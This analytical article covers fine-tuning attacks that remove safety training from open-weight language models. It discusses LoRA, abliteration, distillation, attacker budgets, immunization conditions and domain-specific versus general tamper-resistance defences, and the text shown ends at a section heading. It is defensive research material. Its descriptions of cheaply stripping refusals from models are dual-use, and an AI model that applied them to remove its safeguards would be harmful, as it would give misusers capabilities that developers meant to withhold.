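# Can fine-tuning a language model be made hard for well-funded attackers?

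## Fine-tuning, released weights and the attacker's budget

Tamper resistance is how much an attacker must spend to undo a language model's safeguards by altering the model itself. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and for closed models whose files a thief might copy. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, but anyone who has a copy of the model can train it further, and a little more training usually removes the refusals. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, some meant to block training in a single domain and others to slow training of every kind. It is harder to determine whether any of them could stop an attacker with millions of dollars, or with a noticeable share of the original training budget, than whether they could stop a student with one rented computer.

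### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can use the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, contrasts these files with a developer's know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's memories.

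Pretraining produces most of what is in the weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs trillions of tokens of text through the network in batches. For each batch, the computer measures how badly the network predicted the text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each update is a training step, and a setting called the learning rate scales its size. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from an already trained model and uses much less data.

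Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning. The developer trains the pretrained model on examples of refusals, or rewards the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines the requests it is meant to decline. The model mostly learned the information needed for a harmful answer earlier, during pretraining, and may still retain it. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on compliant answers therefore often doesn't need to teach it anything new, and only has to reverse the comparatively small change made by safety training.

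Attackers rarely need to update every weight. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen and training changes only a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a d × k weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is a small number such as 8. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, this leaves 80,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, report that LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by four orders of magnitude on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with results about as good as those of full fine-tuning. Combining LoRA with quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. The saving in arithmetic is much smaller, because training still has to run every token through the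 whole network and propagate the error signal back, so LoRA mainly changes the hardware that an attacker has to own or rent.

### Three ways to get at a model

Most attackers will download a model that its developer has released, but others may steal one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways thieves might obtain weights, and considers thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced national intelligence operations. The remaining route is a hosted fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads data and the developer trains the model on its own machines, charges by the token and keeps the weights.

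The developer of a hosted model can inspect the data uploaded for fine-tuning, test the resulting model and close the account, although Chan and colleagues note that filters on such services may be easy to get around. After the weights are released or stolen, the developer can do none of this and can rely only on safeguards built into the weights. Commercial chatbots also use separate programs to screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, but a person who runs the weights on a private machine need not run those programs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external filters trivial to disable.

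The defender can act only once, before the weights get out. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show why this matters. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. An attacker can read the paper that describes the defence, wait for better methods, and try again on a fresh copy after every failure. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because the altered weights are as easy to copy as the originals.

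### The parts of an attack budget

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) treats the attacker's budget as central and measures it in training steps. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, f, and a highest acceptable value, φ. A model has strong resistance if f stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker takes. It has weak resistance if f stays there for some minimum number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues in effect rule out strong resistance, since they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, defenders can achieve only weak resistance, so the cost of each training step matters.

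The number of tokens processed in a training step varies enormously, because each step processes one batch and whoever trains the model chooses the batch size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and weights are all public. The 32-billion-parameter version was trained on 8 million tokens per pretraining step. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an academic study with smaller models, used 128 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens per step in its later training, or up to about 262,000 tokens. A modest attack might use 32 short samples per step, or about 16,000 tokens. At these batch sizes, a thousand steps would process between about 16 million and 8 billion tokens.

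Learning rate also makes step counts ambiguous. Ten steps at a low rate may move the weights less than one step at a high rate, and a defence that withstands a thousand steps at a low rate may fail within fifty at a higher one. Learning rate also interacts with batch size. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at twice the peak learning rate of their 7-billion-parameter model, and remark that doubling the batch size partly made up for the difference. A claim that a defence resists a given number of steps therefore means little without the batch size and the range of learning rates tested. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing a range of learning rates, from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it.

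Multiplying training steps by batch size gives the number of tokens. Tokens and model size together determine the compute needed, and the market price of compute determines how much money the attacker needs. Data and skill can't be calculated this way. Removing refusals only requires examples of compliance, which are easy to write or generate, but teaching a model a rare laboratory technique requires texts that may be scarce or secret. Casper and colleagues leave open how much the need for data limits attackers, but they say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

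Attackers need less skill once someone has published a tool. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing safeguards against changes to the weights, names LoRA and abliteration as methods that make tampering more accessible. In abliteration, the attacker finds a direction in the network's internal activity that is associated with refusal and edits the weights to suppress it, without any training.

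### From tokens to dollars

A simple rule connects tokens with compute. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier model family from the same institute, credits the rule to Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass uses about four, because the computer has to work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. LoRA skips most of the calculation for the weights, which lowers the 6 to a little over 4. The rule ignores the extra computation that very long texts require. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, N is the number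 of parameters in use.

In full fine-tuning, the parameter count N is the same as in pretraining, so it cancels out when the two are compared. The attack's compute as a fraction of pretraining compute is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

Olmo 3 32B is a convenient example because its developers documented that they pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens. By the rule, this took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models' energy use, puts the pretraining at about 1.05 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used for such training). Ettinger and colleagues price an Nvidia H100 GPU at $2 per hour, which brings the cost of pretraining to about $2.1 million.

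Suppose an attacker fine-tunes this model for one pass over 10,000 samples of 500 tokens each. That is 5 million tokens, less than one step of the original pretraining, although it would count as 313 steps at the attacker's batch size of 32 samples. Olmo 3's developers processed 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, the attack takes 43 GPU-minutes. In practice the attacker would split the work across about eight GPUs, because full fine-tuning of a model this size does not fit in one GPU's memory. The table compares this attack with runs of 1% and 10% of pretraining, with GPU-hours scaled from the 1.05 million.

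| Training run on Olmo 3 32B | Tokens | Share of pretraining | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 samples of 500 tokens | 5 million | about one millionth | about 1 | about $2 |
| 1% run | 55 billion | 1% | 10,500 | $21,000 |
| 10% run | 550 billion | 10% | 105,000 | $210,000 |
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 100% | 1.05 million | $2.1 million |

The top two rows differ by a factor of about 10,000. Even the 1% run is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens for all training after base training, including safety training. An attacker with 1% of the pretraining budget can train on more text than that. The same money could instead pay for about 10,000 attempts at the small attack, each with different settings,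 which may well be a better way to spend it against a defence that works only for certain learning rates.

Dollar figures are less stable than shares. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) prices an hour on a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, at $14.21, seven times the H100 price above. The dollar figures also leave out salaries, failed runs and data preparation.

### Three attackers

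Three attackers serve as yardsticks in what follows; the budgets of the two larger ones come from an online exchange between researchers in 2024.

The hobbyist has a few hundred dollars, a downloaded model and other people's software. $300 pays for about 150 GPU-hours, enough to fine-tune Olmo 3 32B on roughly 800 million tokens or to run the 10,000-sample attack 150 times. Larger models are harder for the hobbyist to fine-tune, more because of memory than computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Full fine-tuning with common methods takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which for this model would fill some 320 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. LoRA and quantization greatly reduce the number of GPUs needed, but the model still requires more than one.

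A community of enthusiasts, or a company, has about a million dollars. It can hire people who know how to train models, buy or generate data, and search systematically for settings that defeat a defence. Its members may also pool hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a method for training across scattered machines that took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a modern data centre, even though the network was 100 times slower. When such a group succeeds, it can publish the altered weights, and hobbyists then only need to download them.

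The state-level group has a budget of 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining the model it attacks, and may have stolen the weights rather than waited for a release. For Olmo 3 32B, that budget is $21,000 to $210,000, well below the community's $1 million, which would pay for almost half of the model's pretraining. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, took about nine times as much computation by the rule. At the same price per operation, its pretraining would cost around $19 million and the state-level budget would be $190,000 to $1.9 million, so the two attackers have similar budgets for one of the larger open models of 2026. The state-level group has clearly more money only when the model cost more to pretrain. For a model that cost $1 billion, it would have $10 million to $100 million.

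The European Union's guidelines treat whoever modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. By that standard, a run using 10% of the original compute still counts as altering a model rather than making a new one. The retraining ceiling, which is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, is higher. An attacker who can pay that much doesn't need the defended weights, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* leaves such attackers to controls on computing hardware.

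## The argument that a large budget defeats any defence

The budgets of the two larger attackers come from a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Domenic Rosati's *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety* (2024) had proposed a search for methods that make it impossible, hard or expensive to train a model towards a chosen kind of behaviour. A commenter asked what attack budget Rosati had in mind. Rosati's group had tested its own defence with a single pass over 10,000 samples, which the commenter considered tiny next to pretraining. The commenter thought that an open-source community that wanted to unlock a model could spend at least $1 million, perhaps much more, and that China or a large terrorist group could spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The commenter had thought about defending against attackers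 with the largest of these budgets and saw no promising way to block one domain or to make a model hard to fine-tune in general.

Rosati, posting as domenicrosati, conceded having no particular budget in mind. Rosati also conceded that the attacks in the paper were "baby" sized and that defences of this kind would not affect a group able to train a model from scratch, but still thought it valuable to stop everyone who could not afford to do that. Rosati added that if models came to cost billions or trillions of dollars and governments could trace attempts to train one, a defence that pushed the attacker's costs close to those of training from scratch would be quite valuable.

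The two were partly talking about different attackers. The commenter doubted that anything could stop a group with 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget, whereas Rosati's concession was about groups with all of it. Rosati did not explain how a defence could hold at 1% to 10%, and the commenter gave no reasons why it could not. Other work supplies reasons, and together they make an argument like this:

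1. No defence of the weights can raise an attacker's cost above the retraining ceiling.
2. An attacker takes the cheapest route to a harmful model, and a defence makes only some routes more expensive.
3. The defender moves once, and the attacker can then try as often as the budget allows.
4. Enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard.
5. Therefore an attacker with 1% to 10% of the pretraining budget can undo any safeguard.

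The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premises are true. They are consistent with "enough" fine-tuning costing 50% as much as pretraining. The argument also needs the premise that it costs less than 1% as much for every defence anyone could build. That premise is an empirical claim, and most of the disagreement is about it.

### The retraining ceiling

The ceiling is hard to dispute, but its height is less clear. For Olmo 3 32B it is about $2.1 million of computing time, because a newcomer could repeat the training run with the public data and code. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also need the data, the engineers and the experiments that came before the final run to retrain it, so the ceiling is higher than the computing cost.

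However, the attacker may not need an equivalent model, because a smaller or narrower one may be enough for the harm in question. The cost of training an equivalent model also falls as chips and training methods improve. If, for illustration, it halved every year, a group with 10% of the original cost could afford to train one after about three years and four months, and a group with 1% could do so in less than seven years. Even a perfect defence of the weights would lose its value against each group at about that point.

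The cost of retraining limits how expensive a defence can make an attack, but it doesn't determine how close to that limit a defence can get. On Olmo 3 32B, a defence that raised the cost of the $2 attack halfway to the cost of retraining, on a logarithmic scale, would bring it to about $2,000, which is more than the hobbyist has.

### The cheapest route

An attacker's cost is the lowest of several prices:

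cost = min(F, D, R, S)

In the formula, F is the price of fine-tuning the defended model until its safeguards fail, D the price of distillation (training another model to imitate it), R the price of retraining from scratch, and S the price of switching to an undefended model and adapting it if necessary. A prompt that tricks the model into a harmful answer counts as fine-tuning with zero training steps. A defence raises F and perhaps D. If S is $500, a defence that raises F from $2 to $2 million makes the attacker pay only $498 more, because they can switch models instead.

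In distillation, the attacker trains a second model to reproduce the defended model's outputs. Casper and colleagues list distillation, pruning (deleting weights), model merging and quantization among the changes known to weaken safeguards, but say that researchers have not yet studied them as attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Distillation looks most threatening to general defences. A general defence makes the weights hard to train, but the model must still write normally to be useful. An attacker can therefore use it to generate a large amount of ordinary text, train an undefended student on that text, and then fine-tune the student for harmful use. Generating the text adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six for training, so for a teacher and student of equal size the compute is roughly 8 × N × D, where D here is the number of tokens. With 55 billion tokens,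 this would be about 1.3% of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining compute. Whether that many tokens would be enough depends on the student. A student with random initial weights would probably need far more, bringing the compute closer to R, while a fairly capable open model would have less to learn.

A defence that removes one domain of knowledge from a model should resist distillation better. If the teacher model contains no information about a pathogen, distillation can't transfer any, so the attacker has to get it elsewhere.

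An attacker's cheapest option is often to switch to an undefended model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An attacker who finds one of these capable enough can download it, whatever defences newer models have. A defence therefore matters only for a model that is clearly more useful to the attacker than every undefended one, such as the best current open-weight model or a stolen closed model. That advantage may not last long, since estimates that Casper and colleagues cite put the best open models only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A developer that defends its own model gains little if a competitor then releases an equally capable model without a defence.

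### One move against many

A large budget pays for more attempts as well as bigger ones. Suppose each $2 attack on Olmo 3 32B uses its own choice of settings and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating the defence. The hobbyist can afford 150 attempts, which give a 1.5% chance that at least one works. The community can afford 500,000 and is practically certain to succeed.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. If a defence blocks a whole family of attacks, more attempts from that family won't help, and the attacker has to hire people who can invent a different kind of attack. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* asks defenders to look for such attacks using full knowledge of the defence. If a defence works only against gradient methods, which follow the direction in which the error falls fastest, it suggests trying Newton's method,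 which also takes account of how the error surface curves.

So far, attackers who know the defence have done well. Casper and colleagues say that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. At a batch size of 32, several hundred steps is about the size of the $2 attack on Olmo 3 32B, and a tiny fraction of a 1% run.

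That strongly supports the commenter's pessimism about existing defences, but gives weaker support for pessimism about all future ones, because most defenders have also worked with small budgets. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, perhaps during pretraining, and training against a wider range of attacks. A developer could reasonably spend 1% of its pretraining budget on this, and that one expense would protect the model against every attacker. Casper and colleagues also warn that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits, and that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

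### How much fine-tuning is enough

Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. This is easy to accept in the extreme case, because fine-tuning on trillions of tokens is pretraining from an unusual starting point. If the defended weights make a bad starting point, the attacker can replace them with random numbers. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* allows a possible exception for cryptographic methods that would prevent anyone from modifying the weights without authorization. If an attacker can freely read and change the weights, the claim holds because a large enough budget always allows retraining from scratch.

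But "enough" training could mean anything from a few hundred steps to a full pretraining run. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reasons to expect that the attacker will have the advantage. They compare models meant to resist fine-tuning with an older problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them, such as an image with tiny changes to its pixels. That problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, even though the attacker can change only the input. An attacker who holds a language model's weights can change the model too. This attacker can still use any prompt that works without fine-tuning, so safeguards can't be harder to break with both methods than with prompting alone. The attacker can also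 accept damage to the model's other abilities, as long as it still produces the harmful information.

Evaluation also becomes harder. To test a defence against altered images, an evaluator computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction of change that most increases the error, and follows it to find an attack. If the gradient is too irregular to follow, the attack may fail, making a weak defence look strong. Testing a model meant to resist fine-tuning requires a usable gradient with respect to the weights, which Rando and colleagues say often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions. The evaluator also has more settings to choose, and a bad choice can likewise make the attack fail and a weak defence look strong.

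The comparison shows that resisting fine-tuning is at least as hard as resisting prompts, but not how much harder in dollars. A defence against adversarial examples fails if anyone finds a working input, whereas a defence against fine-tuning can succeed by making the working attack expensive. The record on adversarial examples is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a defence could cost an attacker $20,000 or $2 million to break. The difficulty of evaluating defences has a more direct consequence. If a developer announces that its model withstands a million-dollar attack, outsiders should first ask whether anyone has spent that much trying to break it.

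### What a defence below the ceiling is worth

Most people who might misuse a model are not states. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that most attackers won't be able to afford to train a capable model from scratch. *On excluding dangerous information from training* similarly argues for leaving hazardous material out of the training data, because a malicious actor would then have to train an advanced model or obtain the weights of one and fine-tune it further, and either would take significant know-how, money and time. On this view, a defence is worth having if it stops some attackers, even though it can't stop all.

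How many attackers a defence stops depends on the attack's starting price. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports removing the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta with one GPU and less than $200. Suppose a new defence multiplies the cost of such an attack by 100, from $200 to $20,000. The table compares these prices with the three attackers' budgets. The state-level budget is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining cost of $19 million, and the comparison assumes that an attack on that model would also cost $200 without the defence.

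| Attacker | Budget | Attacks affordable at $200 | Attacks affordable at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $300 | 1 | 0 |
| Community or company | $1 million | 5,000 | 50 |
| State-level group | $190,000 to $1.9 million | 950 to 9,500 | 9 to 95 |

The defence stops only the hobbyist. The community can still make 50 attempts, and the state-level group can make at least nine. To make even one attempt too expensive for the community, the defence would have to multiply the cost by more than 5,000. The starting cost matters as much as the multiplier. If the attack costs $2 without the defence, as in the Olmo example, the same hundredfold increase raises the cost to $200, which the hobbyist can still afford.

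Whether a defence keeps out even the hobbyist depends on what other attackers do. Sixty-seven hobbyists with $300 each could together pay for one $20,000 attack. If any group that can afford the attack publishes the altered weights, S in the formula drops to the price of a download for everyone else. A state might well keep them to itself, but a community of enthusiasts would have little reason to. A defence that stops the hobbyist but not the community may therefore protect an open-weight model only until the community breaks it and publishes the weights.

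A government could still use that interval to prepare for the misuse it expects, for example by strengthening its checks on orders of dangerous biological materials. But the computation alone won't delay attackers much. At $2 per GPU-hour, the $20,000 attack takes 10,000 GPU-hours, which is about 14 months on one GPU but only four days on 100. A defence delays attackers longer if they have to discover a new method to break it. The delay stops mattering once an undefended model of similar ability appears.

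### Monitoring large training runs

Rosati's other reply combines the defence with compute governance, meaning rules and monitoring for the use of large amounts of computing power. An ordinary fine-tuning attack is far too small to notice among the legitimate work on rented GPUs. A defence that forced the attacker into a run nearly as large as pretraining might make the attack visible. The same monitoring would discourage the attacker from retraining a model from scratch, which the defence alone cannot prevent.

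The defence would have to be very strong for this to work. If a rule required anyone who trains with more than 10²⁴ operations to report it, a defence would have to multiply the compute needed for the 10,000-sample attack on Olmo 3 32B, about 10¹⁸ operations, by a million to reach the threshold. Even retraining the whole model would only just exceed it. The threshold is easier to reach with larger models. If pretraining took 10²⁷ operations, an attack that used 1% of that compute would exceed the threshold tenfold. This is why Rosati's scenario involves models that cost billions of dollars or more.

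Attackers could also try to hide a large training run by spreading it across several data centres. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes work by Google DeepMind that makes training across distant data centres about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. It points out that much AI policy relies on monitoring large data centres, and this kind of training reduces the need for a single large one. Inspectors would then have to track chips or rented computing time across many sites and countries.

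The rule would also affect the three attackers unequally. At the Olmo prices, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the imagined threshold, so the community could spend its whole budget on one run without having to report it. A state with its own data centres could ignore the rule unless other countries had the right to inspect them. Monitoring at this level would mainly expose groups that have several million dollars but must rent their hardware, such as a large terrorist organisation or a state without enough of its own chips.

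## How blocking one domain differs from blocking all fine-tuning

The LessWrong commenter was pessimistic about blocking fine-tuning both in one harmful domain and altogether, but solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. The two problems also differ in the most a defence could ever force an attacker to spend.

### The two problems

Let T(w, X) be the fewest training steps an attacker starting from weights w needs to bring the error on a dataset X below a chosen level. The developer has ordinary weights w₀ and wants to release defended weights w* that work about as well for people who don't fine-tune them.

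A domain-specific defence targets one harmful dataset H and leaves harmless datasets alone:

T(w*, H) ≫ T(w₀, H), but T(w*, B) ≈ T(w₀, B) for every harmless dataset B.

A general defence makes no such distinction:

T(w*, X) ≫ T(w₀, X) for every dataset X.

This notation simplifies the definitions that researchers use. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, study the general problem. They look for a one-time change to the model before release that slows training on any data without changing the model's outputs. Their method also blocks harmless training, which they call a limitation, and they leave a more selective version to future work. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, study the domain-specific problem. They try to slow training on a given harmful dataset while keeping harmless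 training possible.

### The four immunization conditions

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al.) sets out four conditions for a successful defence. One is resistance, which in its weak form means that T(w*, H), the amount of training the attack needs to succeed, exceeds the attacker's budget. This assumes that the model does badly at the harmful task before the attack, since otherwise T is already zero.

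Stability requires the defended model, before anyone fine-tunes it, to score about as well as the original on a reference set of harmless tasks. The defended model should also be no easier to trick with prompts than the original.

A defence needs to generalise because the defender rarely has the attacker's data. A defence built with one sample of toxic text should also resist training on a different sample of toxic text. It is harder to resist training on another kind of harm, such as answers to dangerous questions. Researchers can test this by leaving one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the data used to build the defence and then fine-tuning the model on that category.

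Trainability means the defended model can still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed. If the original model needs t₂ steps to reach a given score, the defended model should reach about the same score in t₁ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| below a small tolerance. The test has to use tasks the model does badly on before training, because otherwise a model that can't learn anything might pass.

A general defence deliberately gives up trainability. In return, it generalises automatically, because a model that resists training on every dataset resists whichever one the attacker uses. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* makes trainability optional for this reason, but warns that without it people with harmless aims would feel pressure to undo the defence. That could increase the attacker's effective budget. A hospital that wants to adapt a model to its own records, or a company that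 wants it to write in a house style, would have a reason to pay for an unlocking tool, which malicious users could then download.

### Choosing what to block

A domain-specific defence covers only the harms that someone has specified. Nguyen and colleagues' method, for example, measures the model's error on harmful examples and adjusts the weights so that a step of training on them reduces that error only slightly. Somebody has to decide which examples count as harmful and collect them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* acknowledges that definitions of harm are contentious and may protect some groups at the expense of others.

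In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to expect a developer to know how people will reuse a released model. They want a defence that works without knowledge of the attacker's data, aims or training method. They also want trusted users to be able to fine-tune the model, so the developer can share a secret with them that prevents some, but not all, of the damage the defence does to fine-tuning.

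Specifying the domain well may still not be enough, because its data can resemble harmless data too closely. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyse a simple case in which the model is linear and the attacker trains only a final layer on top of fixed features. The speed of training depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the error surface. After t steps, the squared distance to the best weights is at most

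(1 − 1/κ)^t × (the squared distance at the start).

When κ is large, this upper limit on the remaining distance falls slowly. Nguyen and colleagues point out that training may still be fast, because the actual distance can be smaller than the limit. They argue that the defender must also keep the harmful gradients small.

Zheng and colleagues call a linear model immunized if its features make κ much larger for the harmful task without raising κ or hurting performance on the harmless one. Whether such features exist depends on the directions in which the two datasets vary. If both datasets have the same main directions in the same order, no features can both maximize κ for the harmful task and minimize it for the harmless one.

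A toy example with two features shows why. Suppose the harmful data produce curvatures of 4 and 1 along the two features, and the harmless data produce 1 and 4, so κ is 4 for both. The defender rescales the first feature so that its curvature rises 16-fold. The harmful curvatures become 64 and 1, so κ rises to 64, while the harmless ones become 16 and 4, so κ stays at 4. But if both datasets start with curvatures of 4 and 1, the same change raises κ to 64 for both and slows training on both.

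Zheng and colleagues also report that their method works on nonlinear image-recognition networks, which their theory doesn't cover. For language models, the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that overlap between domains limits selective defences.

### Locked knowledge and missing knowledge

A model that resists all fine-tuning would also resist fine-tuning in biology, but attackers may still be able to extract hazardous biological knowledge it already contains. Rosati and colleagues' method leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so any such knowledge stays in the weights, and a prompt that gets round the refusals works as well as before. They acknowledge that open-weight models remain exposed to prompting attacks and distillation.

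A domain-specific defence can leave a model without knowledge of that domain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of language models' pretraining data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. An attacker who gets past such a model's refusals gains little, because the model doesn't know enough to answer well.

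However, Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning restored knowledge that researchers thought they had removed from a model, which suggests that many unlearning methods only hide knowledge. Leaving documents out of pretraining can keep a model from learning the material at all, but according to Rathi and Radford, the study *Deep Ignorance* found that this does not protect against an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

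If a domain block must leave harmless datasets easy to learn, an attacker can also get around it by training on the ones closest to the forbidden domain. Someone who can't train a model on a dangerous virus directly might train it on related harmless viruses and general laboratory methods, so that it has much less left to learn. Nguyen and colleagues cite cases where fine-tuning on text that was only related to the unlearned knowledge brought that knowledge back.

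Small amounts of forbidden text can also slip into permitted data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which contained short French phrases. A defender who blocked French books but permitted English ones would have missed those phrases.

### How high each kind could push the price

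Suppose a domain-specific defence works perfectly, so that the model knows nothing about the harmful domain and no shortcut can restore that knowledge. The model can still read, reason and learn other subjects as well as before, because it must stay trainable for other uses. Overcoming the defence therefore can't take the attacker much more work than teaching the domain to a capable model that was never trained on it.

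A defender might try to make the weights worse at learning the domain than those of a model that simply doesn't know it. But the attacker could then distil the model into an undefended student and teach the student the domain instead, so the defence would add at most the work of distillation. This limit is inferred from the definition of the problem and has not been measured.

The size of a filtered domain gives a rough idea of how much compute an attacker would need to train a model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens in a main stage and 50 billion in a final one. Its strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final one. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, or 8.5% of the total. An attacker who trained on all of them would use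 8.5% as much compute as pretraining did.

For Olmo 3 32B, the same share comes to about $180,000, which is more than a hobbyist can pay but within the state-level group's budget. This estimate is probably too high, because a filter that removes one document in twelve must catch a lot of harmless biology, which the attacker can skip. The table shows how the computing cost falls if the attacker needs less text.

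| Text needed on Olmo 3 32B | Share of pretraining | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 0.002% | about $40 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.02% | about $380 |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.2% | about $3,800 |
| 470 billion tokens | 8.5% | about $180,000 |
| 5.5 trillion tokens (complete retraining) | 100% | about $2.1 million |

A hundred million tokens is about 10,000 scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each. If that were enough to teach the domain, even a perfect block would add only $40 to the attacker's computing bill.

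Rathi and Radford report a much larger figure, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine after removing medical tokens. This means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered model's poor prediction of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's pretraining compute. The figure does not measure the compute an attacker needs, because an attacker who fine-tunes the filtered model on medical text alone does not have to repeat the pretraining 7,000 times.

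Blocking all fine-tuning could in principle cost the attacker more than blocking one domain. If the weights can't learn anything new, the attacker can't teach them even a small missing domain. The attacker's cost could then approach that of retraining the model from scratch, provided that distilling it or switching to another model costs as much. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can distil the model or retrain it from scratch. The methods they analyse also impose a much lower cost than retraining, since a skilled attacker can undo them by adding layers to the model.

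The commenter's pessimism is therefore easier to justify for domain-specific defences than for general ones. For a small domain with public texts, the ceiling on an attacker's cost is far below 1% of the pretraining budget, and a better defence can't raise it. The definition of the problem sets no such limit for general defences, so pessimism about them has to be based on what attackers can do to the weights or on cheaper ways around the defences.

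### When data costs more than computation

All the prices in the table assume that the attacker already has the text. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also assumes an attacker with enough harmful data. But in some domains, the data may be harder to get than the compute.

Suppose the attacker needs 10 million tokens of instructional text, or about 7.5 million words, that only specialists can write. If a specialist writes 1,000 words an hour and charges $100 an hour, the text takes 7,500 hours and costs $750,000. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 32B on it once would cost about $4. The specialists would also have to keep the work secret, and an attacker who can hire them may not need the model.

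The need for secret data doesn't necessarily make a defence stronger, though. If nobody has published a technique, the undefended model probably wasn't trained on it, so the attacker has to supply it with or without the defence. Leaving a domain out of pretraining makes the attacker's data collection harder only where the developer had texts that the attacker can't easily get, such as licensed journals or material from experts on its staff.

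Attackers can recover public text much more easily. To remove medicine from their training data, Rathi and Radford built a small classifier that marks medical tokens and takes little compute to run compared with pretraining. An attacker could run the same kind of classifier over public web pages and keep the text it marks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also warns that datasets gathered to build a defence could help attackers if researchers publish them.

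An attacker facing a general defence needs different resources. If the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, the attacker needs hardly any text about the domain, but must either find a prompt that works or pay for the compute and skill to unlock the model. Only an attacker who wants to add something the model never learned also needs data.

### Biology and hacking

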